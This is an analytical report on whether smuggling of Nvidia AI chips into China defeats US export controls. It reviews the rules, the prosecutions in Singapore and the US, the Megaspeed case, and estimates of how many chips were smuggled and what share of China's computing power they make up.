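# The chip smuggling argument: does diversion of AI chips defeat export controls?

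## The controls, the smuggling argument and what would count as defeat

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Large numbers of those chips have reached China anyway, through shell companies, front data centers and transit countries. Some people conclude that Washington should enforce the controls more strictly, and others that the controls cannot work. Whether smuggling defeats the controls depends on how many chips get through and on the purpose of the controls, which US officials have never settled.

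### How AI chips reach their users

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Companies link thousands of them together to train a model (adjust its billions of internal numbers using data) and then run it for users. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, designs its chips and has TSMC make them in Taiwan. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro Computer mount the chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines to cloud companies or distributors. Distributors sell to resellers, who sell to whoever runs the data center, and each sale adds another company between Nvidia and that operator.

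The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. To get a licence for a transaction, the exporter names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. A controlled chip is an AI chip that needs such a licence for some destinations or buyers because of its performance. A server containing controlled chips needs a licence if it is bound for Shanghai, but has generally not needed one if it is sold to a company in Singapore or Malaysia, unless the buyer's parent company is Chinese.

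Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that the rules forbid, usually after a sale that looked lawful. Smuggling is diversion in which the chip physically enters China, often by transshipment through a third country that was never its real destination. Remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips over the internet from a data center abroad, is a separate matter.

The October 2022 rule barred Chinese buyers from chips that exceeded fixed thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. It also covered chips made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, according to the Center for a New American Security's commentary *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023). Nvidia slowed the data links on its chips, kept most of their computing speed, and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Insight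 into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS concluded China could still train models on hardware very close to the best. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition.

The 2023 rule scores each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the strictest category, and a second measure, the score divided by the chip's area, catches smaller chips. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion and scores nearly 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368, which was low enough at the time to need no licence.

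Because these chips differ so much, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's rated speed by that of one H100. The speeds listed in *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, put Nvidia's GB200 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei at about 0.8, and the H20 at 0.15. The unit ignores memory and software, which matters for the H20. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) pointed out that the H20 lags the H100 in initial training but excels at generating text, which newer training methods need in large amounts.

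What China may lawfully buy has changed several times:

- In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which stopped its sale. In July it let sales resume.
- In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a relative of the H100 with about six times the power of the H20. BIS made this a rule on 13 January 2026.
- By mid-November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China, although Washington still permitted it.

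The January rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Tang and Tran (2026) set out its conditions in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users, and the chips must pass through a US laboratory so that Washington can collect a 25 percent tariff. The rule did not allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

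Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 a Commerce official said a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. By then Beijing was limiting imports. It licensed them case by case and, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, made both companies keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

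Any count of smuggled chips has to account for these dates, because the same H20 could be contraband in May 2025 and a lawful import that autumn.

### One premise, two conclusions

Laid out in steps, the smuggling argument looks like this:

1. The controls exist to keep China's computing power for AI below what it would otherwise be.
2. Many controlled chips leak into China.
3. The leak is large enough to undo most of what the controls would otherwise achieve.
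4. So smuggling defeats the controls.

People tend to argue for step 2 and then skip to step 4. Step 3 is the difficult one because it requires comparing the number of smuggled chips with the number China would have bought in a free market, which nobody can observe. A hundred thousand smuggled chips would be a very large criminal case, but they would defeat the controls only if China would not have bought many more than that in a free market.

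Step 4 is also not enough to determine what a government should do. That depends on whether more enforcement could reduce diversion without imposing too great a burden, and people who agree about the diversion disagree about this.

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, draws the first conclusion. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, written after a run of indictments in 2026, he called for "stronger enforcement so that the next billion-dollar smuggling case marks real progress". His best evidence is that the US government spent $122 million on policing export controls in all of 2025, while prosecutors in one case alleged $2.5 billion of smuggled goods. The comparison shows that the government has not yet tried well-funded enforcement, but it doesn't show how much smuggling a larger budget would catch.

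*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, takes the opposite view. It argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China. Leakage is one of its three reasons. The other two, which would hold even without smuggling, are that developers get more out of each chip through better algorithms, and that a country gains from AI by spreading it through its economy as well as by building the strongest model. The comment recommends adding further layers, such as checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud, rather than repealing the controls.

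Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and called the controls a "failure" in May 2025, but for a different reason. "Chinese AI researchers will use their own chips," he said, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025). That reason is in tension with the smuggling argument. Buyers pay smugglers for what they cannot get at home, so a large trade in smuggled Nvidia chips is evidence that Chinese chips were not yet good enough or plentiful enough. Advocates of the controls can accept step 2 in full and cite it as proof that the controls are having an effect.

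### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to close the gap between countries that needed a licence and those that did not. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarises the rule's three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and adversaries, including China, stayed under strict controls. A country in the middle tier could import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, not counting chips imported under special authorisations. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* stresses that the rule also covered where buyers could install chips and how they had to secure them.

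The rule would have required a shell company in a third country to justify itself to BIS before a large purchase. The national cap would have limited diversion, since traders cannot pass on to China more chips than their country receives. It would also have given governments a new reason to stop diversion, because every chip that left Malaysia for China, for example, would have come out of Malaysia's own allowance.

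Small orders were the weak spot. A buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders did not count against the national cap. Thirty shell companies each placing one such order could have bought 51,000 chips, more than the cap.

No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, that it would rescind the rule and had told its officers not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives as reasons that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these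 reasons concerns whether the rule would have stopped smugglers. BIS promised a replacement and issued guidance the same day on how companies could protect their supply chains against diversion. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had advised keeping some version of the country tiers whatever else changed.

### Anthropic and Nvidia in 2025

Two weeks before the repeal, Anthropic had urged the government to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it. Its March submission had already asked for controls on the H20, which came in April. In its April filing it made three further requests:

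- **Tiers.** Middle-tier countries with secure data centers should be able to obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. A country at high risk of smuggling should have to sign one before it could host more than 50,000 chips from US companies. It would align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
- **The licence-free threshold.** BIS should lower the 1,700-chip limit, because buyers could split a large purchase into orders just beneath it. Anthropic proposed no figure of its own.
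- **Enforcement.** BIS should get more money, and more staff and tools for analysis and monitoring.

Anthropic listed cases of varying quality to show that smuggling was a serious threat. The two that drew attention were processors in a prosthetic baby bump and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. Both incidents happened, in 2022 and 2023, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* confirmed. But the woman with the false belly was carrying about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, according to Anthropic's own footnote. A third case involved 53,000 chips, worth $12 million, that passed through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 a chip, when an H100 cost some $23,500 on Anthropic's figures, so these were not data-center AI chips either, and the trade began two years before the AI chip rule existed. The filing's stronger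 evidence was a Singapore prosecution over $390 million of servers and press reports of smuggling operations that regularly handled deals above $100 million.

Nvidia responded to the colourful part of the smuggling claims. A spokesperson said American firms should not "tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" travel in baby bumps or beside lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) also includes Anthropic's response, which referred back to the shell companies.

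On 17 May, four days after the repeal, Huang went beyond ridicule and told Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that Nvidia's newest system, at nearly two tons, is too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that customers who want to keep buying monitor themselves carefully.

The weight of a rack is an obstacle to someone hiding it in luggage. It is no obstacle to a company that buys the rack lawfully in one country and books freight to another, and that is how diversion usually works. Many controlled chips also travel in eight-chip servers, which are far lighter. As for self-monitoring, Singapore already had an investigation open when Huang spoke. (In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he does believe smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman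 (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported.)

Both companies had a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang had warned lawmakers that the Diffusion Rule would force it to "retreat from the rest of the world". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys computing power in a market that its own filing described as short of supply, so chips kept from foreign buyers could go to American laboratories. Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security is bigger than any one company's interest. A commercial motive does not make a claim false, but the case for or against diversion should rest on better sources than these two companies.

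### Chips as fissile material

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a more thorough scheme than the Diffusion Rule. Governments would treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium and know where each one is. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a clean record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale and relocation. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Satellite images would expose undeclared data centers. Officials would verify the disposal of worn-out or obsolete chips, so that chips reported as disposed of could not be resold. In the paper's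 example, a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. An inspector visiting the facility would find fewer chips than it had declared.

Much of the comparison between chips and uranium holds. Both are physical and countable, only a few producers can make them, and quantity matters. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a manufacturer can build in features that report a chip's location or disable it.

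In other respects the comparison is weaker. Uranium has few lawful buyers, while thousands of companies want AI chips, so inspecting every chip would take a far larger inspectorate. Unlike uranium, chips can be used from another country over the internet. They also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so smugglers have to keep getting new ones.

The most important difference for judging defeat is that a bomb needs a minimum quantity of material, which a single theft can supply, while computing power has no such threshold in a contest between large states. Twice the chips give roughly twice the computation, so a small leak gives a small benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they hope that China will come to guard its own chips for the same reasons. A leak of one percent might be a disaster if the chips went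 to a terrorist group, but it would make little difference to China, which buys chips by the hundred thousand and makes its own.

### Three tests of defeat

How much leakage the controls can survive therefore depends on their aim. Tang and Tran found that Washington had not settled on one as of early 2026. It might want to cap China's capability, slow its progress, or only shape the conditions under which it develops. There is no official yardstick, but three tests cover most of what people mean when they call the controls defeated. Let S be the computing power of the smuggled chips now in China, L that of the chips China imported lawfully, and D that of the chips it made itself, all in H100-equivalents.

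**The share test** is whether smuggled chips make up most of China's computing power, that is, whether S is more than half of S + L + D. It is the easiest of the three to apply because every term refers to hardware that exists, but it can mislead. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power, 60 of them smuggled, and would have had 300 in a free market. Smuggled chips supply most of China's computing power, but the controls have still denied it two-thirds of what it would have had.

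**The counterfactual test** asks whether S + L + D has reached the total computing power China would have without controls. This comes closest to step 3 of the smuggling argument, but it is also the hardest test to apply because that total has to be estimated. Past orders give a hint of its size. Chinese firms received about a million H20s in 2024 and ordered another 1.3 million before the April 2025 restriction, according to press reports that Anthropic collected, even though Nvidia had deliberately weakened the chip. A free market would also have changed D, because Chinese buyers with open access to Nvidia would have had less reason to pay for Huawei's chips. If China did reach the total, smuggling would be to blame only if China needed S to get there, since domestic factories or licensed H200s could also make up the difference.

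**The gap test** is whether the leak lets Chinese developers close the distance to the leading American models. Politicians care about this test most, and it is the easiest to misread, because the gap can narrow for reasons other than smuggling. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model startled American observers in January 2025, had bought 10,000 A100s before any rule forbade it, and it saved computation through clever engineering. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still named the chip embargo as his main constraint, and estimated that Chinese laboratories need two to four times as much computing power to match an American result. The effect of smuggling on the gap also depends on who gets the chips, as well as how many there are. Tens of thousands of chips could help China's best model a good deal if they were all in one laboratory's cluster, but would do little for it if they were scattered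 among small buyers.

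## The evidence that chips are being diverted

All three tests need a value for S, the computing power of the smuggled chips in China, but nobody can measure it directly. Researchers, reporters and prosecutors rely on advertisements, interviews, sales contracts, customs data and court filings. This evidence ranges in strength from advertisements, which show little more than that a trader hoped to sell something, to guilty pleas, which show that a particular person took part in a particular scheme.

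In late 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald found little smuggling but predicted that it would grow, in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined possible routes and quantities that October. Smuggling was probably low partly because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800 until that month, so few needed smuggled chips.

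### Advertisements, sellers and contracts

Reporters found a busier market in 2024, when The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. This count is weak evidence of how many chips are being diverted, because a distributor may have no chips, may be offering the same batch as several other brokers, or may hold A100s that entered China before the rules existed.

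Sellers' statements are somewhat better evidence, because a reporter can question the seller and ask to see documents. GZERO Media described vendors in Shenzhen's electronics market who claimed to be selling hundreds or thousands of A100s and H100s. Representatives of 11 companies told the New York Times that they sold or transported banned chips, and one vendor showed messages about a delivery of more than 2,000 chips for $103 million. The Information described eight smuggling networks and an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Both deals come to about $50,000 a chip with the server included, roughly twice Anthropic's figure for an H100 alone. The agreement between two separate reports is mildly reassuring. Still, sellers like to exaggerate their reach, and adding their claims together would count some chips twice.

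The Financial Times' 2025 article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* draws on dozens of sales contracts, along with company filings and interviews. In May 2025, shortly after Washington stopped sales of the H20, several Chinese distributors began selling the B200, a banned Blackwell chip, to companies that supply data centers for Chinese AI groups. These sales left paperwork because Chinese law does not forbid people in China to receive and sell the chips. Contracts list quantities and prices and are harder to fake than advertisements, but they don't prove that the chips were delivered.

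Financing documents can identify the final user, which most other evidence cannot. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Chinese filings according to which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers and acquired them from a company controlled by an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

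### Trade and procurement records

Customs forms and tender documents are useful evidence of diversion because the people who fill them in have no reporter to impress. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and were bought through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. In November, Yang (2026) also reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that universities under US sanctions had bought Nvidia chips.

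C4ADS also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, around the price of a single eight-chip server.

These sums are tiny compared with the billions in the criminal cases, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade. It counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly, and its government records covered about six months. Smugglers often avoid leaving such documents. A source in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* says they doctor export papers and mislabel goods. The study is therefore good evidence that the routes exist and that state-linked institutions buy through them, but it is almost no use for estimating the total size of the trade.

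### The routes through Singapore and Malaysia

Smugglers obtain chips outside China in two main ways. Some use shell companies, which are easy to replace but each buy only a modest number of servers to pass on. Others use a front data center, a company that presents itself as a cloud business and orders servers by the thousand. A front data center can move far more chips, but an outsider can check whether it has enough buildings and electricity to run what it bought. Grunewald writes that in most of the large alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received many more chips than it had a clear use for.

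Singapore and Malaysia come up repeatedly because exporters have generally not needed a licence to sell there, and both have busy ports and many electronics distributors. Malaysia is also building so many data centers that a very large order can look normal.

Singapore also comes up in discussions of smuggling because many multinational companies handle their invoices there for Nvidia goods delivered elsewhere. The Economist reported that Singapore accounted for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue despite having few end users, while China's share had fallen from about 22 percent before the controls to 13 percent. Nvidia's accounts assigned revenue to the country where the customer received the bill, so these figures do not show that Chinese demand moved to Singapore. Nvidia put actual shipments to Singapore at under 2 percent of its revenue in that financial year, and Singapore's government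 put them at under 1 percent.

Singapore could still be a transit point despite the low figure. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so even 1 percent is $1.3 billion of hardware, more than three times the $390 million in the fraud case that Singapore opened in 2025.

In the Singapore case, servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, according to preliminary findings in Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four companies and four people, and authorities had seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars. On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on 41 counts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) links the counts to 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips if each had eight. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional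 Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) confirms that two more companies also face charges.

The central charge is fraud by false representation, which alleges that the accused lied to the server suppliers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls as such, but its government says it will not tolerate companies using Singapore to deceive suppliers. A conviction would therefore prove that the accused lied, but not necessarily that the servers reached China. Grunewald adds that the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused in Singapore of running a smuggling operation. The executive has pleaded not guilty.

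Malaysia responded in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export US-made AI chips or move them through the country. Malaysia and Singapore both widened their investigations in November 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported.

### The US prosecutions

An indictment is still an allegation, but it carries more weight than a press report because prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, and they can use evidence from search warrants and seized messages to do it. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. The allegations cover billions of dollars' worth of chips.

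Most of that money comes from a single case. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. The central allegation is that, from around 2024, the defendants used a Southeast Asian company as a pass-through to hide customers in China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

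The $2.5 billion figure is the value of all the servers that the pass-through company bought. Prosecutors specifically describe about $510 million of those servers as going to China, in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They do not say that the rest stayed in Southeast Asia, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok company called OBON. By Grunewald's estimate, $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

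Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to see after the real ones were gone. If that is true, a correct server count is weak evidence that the real servers are still there.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is much better evidence than the indictment because a participant has now admitted in court that the conspiracy existed. It does not establish how many servers reached China, and it does not bind Liaw, who denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*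 (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's jury trial, due in November, has been delayed until March 2027.

The other cases are smaller:

- **Texas.** Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, counting attempted exports.
- **Florida.** In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over the export of 400 A100s to China and attempts to send newer chips.
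- **California.** In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with sending chips to China by way of Singapore and Malaysia.

Taiwanese prosecutors brought a chip-smuggling indictment of their own in August 2026.

The pleas by Sun and Hsu establish that organised smuggling exists, but they are a poor guide to its size because they cover only people investigators caught. Epoch AI, a research group, has built a database of diversion allegations to estimate how much more there is.

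### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting is generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also shipped some chips into China, which the company categorically denies.

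Trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald, leaving about 50,000 not found. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one".

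*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also draws on Bloomberg's reporting but describes the gap differently. It says the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Chips missing from a sales tally may be in a rack that Nvidia didn't know about, whereas chips missing from a warehouse may be in China. Neither version shows that 50,000 chips were smuggled. Nvidia's assurances are not conclusive either, because two of the eight data-center operators it told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

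Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 and says the ban still holds, except for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department has allowed. Yet Malaysian records show that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. The chips may have come from a server maker or reseller. If so, Nvidia's ban did not stop Megaspeed from getting large numbers of new chips.

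Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive (no relation to Jensen Huang), told The Information that she helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That would exceed everything in the Super Micro indictment, but the allegation rests on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many of the chips passed through Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's ownership could matter as much as the missing chips. C4ADS found a network of owners behind the company who may have ties to China. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, the sales would have needed a US licence even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

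Accounts of the US investigation conflict. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the New York Times version. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents on the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official above them, had permitted the contact. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials feared that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

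On 16 November 2026 the two departments published their own chronology, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang together with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

In both accounts, the case moved to the Justice Department and is now criminal. They differ on whether this was a routine escalation or a response to Nvidia's intervention. The departments' statement does not mention Teter's emails, so it leaves the most serious part of the Times account unanswered.

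### Huang's Senate testimony

Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that chips are smuggled, but he placed the problem far from Nvidia. He said the chips leak "from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His concession is useful evidence that smuggling happens because it went against his company's interest, but he didn't estimate how many chips are smuggled.

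He also explained the ban on Megaspeed. Nvidia's staff had tried to inspect Megaspeed's data centers, where servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months, and came to think that the company did not want them to look in every box. A few months earlier, Teter had reportedly given a White House official another reason, the bad publicity around Alice Huang.

Huang still denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and that he had not believed it was diverting chips. Mollman reported that when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and pointed to that belief. His answer addressed only one customer, although his 2025 denial had covered all AI chip diversion. He also testified that he had known since 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, according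 to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The investigation was not proof of diversion, but it was a reason to be more cautious than he was in 2025.

In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, Huang also says that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or turn over records. According to the government's chronology, however, Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025. Huang may have meant only requests made to him personally.

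Nvidia is changing how it polices its sales. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang, and Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. In 2025 Huang relied on customers to monitor themselves, but he no longer does. He told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together to stop it.

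## How many chips were smuggled and what they add to China's computing power

Researchers estimate the total number of smuggled chips from the smuggling they can observe. One method uses evidence from outside China, adding up the chips that investigators say went missing and scaling up to account for undetected schemes. Another multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells.

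Both methods need numbers that no one has measured, so researchers give each number a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval contains nine-tenths of the results. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that the researchers built into the model, so it can miss the true figure if an assumption behind every draw is wrong.

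### The estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, modelled two routes into China. On the first, many sellers each obtain a modest number of chips through shell companies. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Typical values, about 75 sellers each moving 130 chips a month, give roughly 117,000 chips a year.

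The second route is through front data centers. Grunewald and Fist modeled it as one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They thought it 75 percent likely that only the shell-company route was operating at scale, 20 percent likely that both were, and 5 percent likely that their whole framework was wrong.

The median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with plausible totals from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggled chips made up an estimated 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year (median 10 percent), and 1 to 30 percent of its capacity for inference, or running finished models (median 6 percent).

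The first route depends heavily on a count of sellers taken largely from online advertisements. But if the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the model probably gave too little weight to large buyers posing as ordinary data-center customers.

### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both methods and covers 2024 and 2025. For the diversion estimate, Epoch collected allegations about roughly 157,000 diverted or missing chips. Many were Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s, so the total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of these, Megaspeed for 111,000, and all other cases for 30,000. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did.

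Epoch then chose a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that reporters or investigators have found. Its median was about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the top of the range as 60. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch used tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third, as guides.

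A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose that half of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 141,000, reached China. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

- At 80 percent, about 176,000 H100-equivalents.
- At 25 percent, about 564,000.
- At 10 percent, about 1.4 million.

Leaving out Megaspeed, which denies shipping chips to China, cuts the middle figure to about 342,000. The calculation also assumes that investigators are equally likely to find large and small schemes. If large schemes are easier to find, the two big cases may already account for a large share of the smuggled chips, and dividing by 25 percent exaggerates the total.

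Epoch's full diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its resale model, which counts sellers in China much as Grunewald and Fist did, has a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The low end of the combined interval is higher than that of either model because Epoch averaged random draws from the two models, which narrows the range as if their errors were unrelated. But both models use some of the same press reports, so a total below 290,000 is more plausible than the combined interval suggests.

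Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from customs officers classifying goods differently, and not every server holds AI chips. But the figure covers only one transit country, so a total in the low hundreds of thousands or more is quite plausible.

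### The smuggled share of China's computing power

The alleged total of smuggled chips, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, is about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported lawfully or made itself, according to Epoch. This implies a lawful and domestic stock of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The shares below are calculated from these figures.

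| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled chips | All chips in China | Smuggled share | China's share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 0 | 1.2 million | 0% | 6% |
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 9% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 14% |

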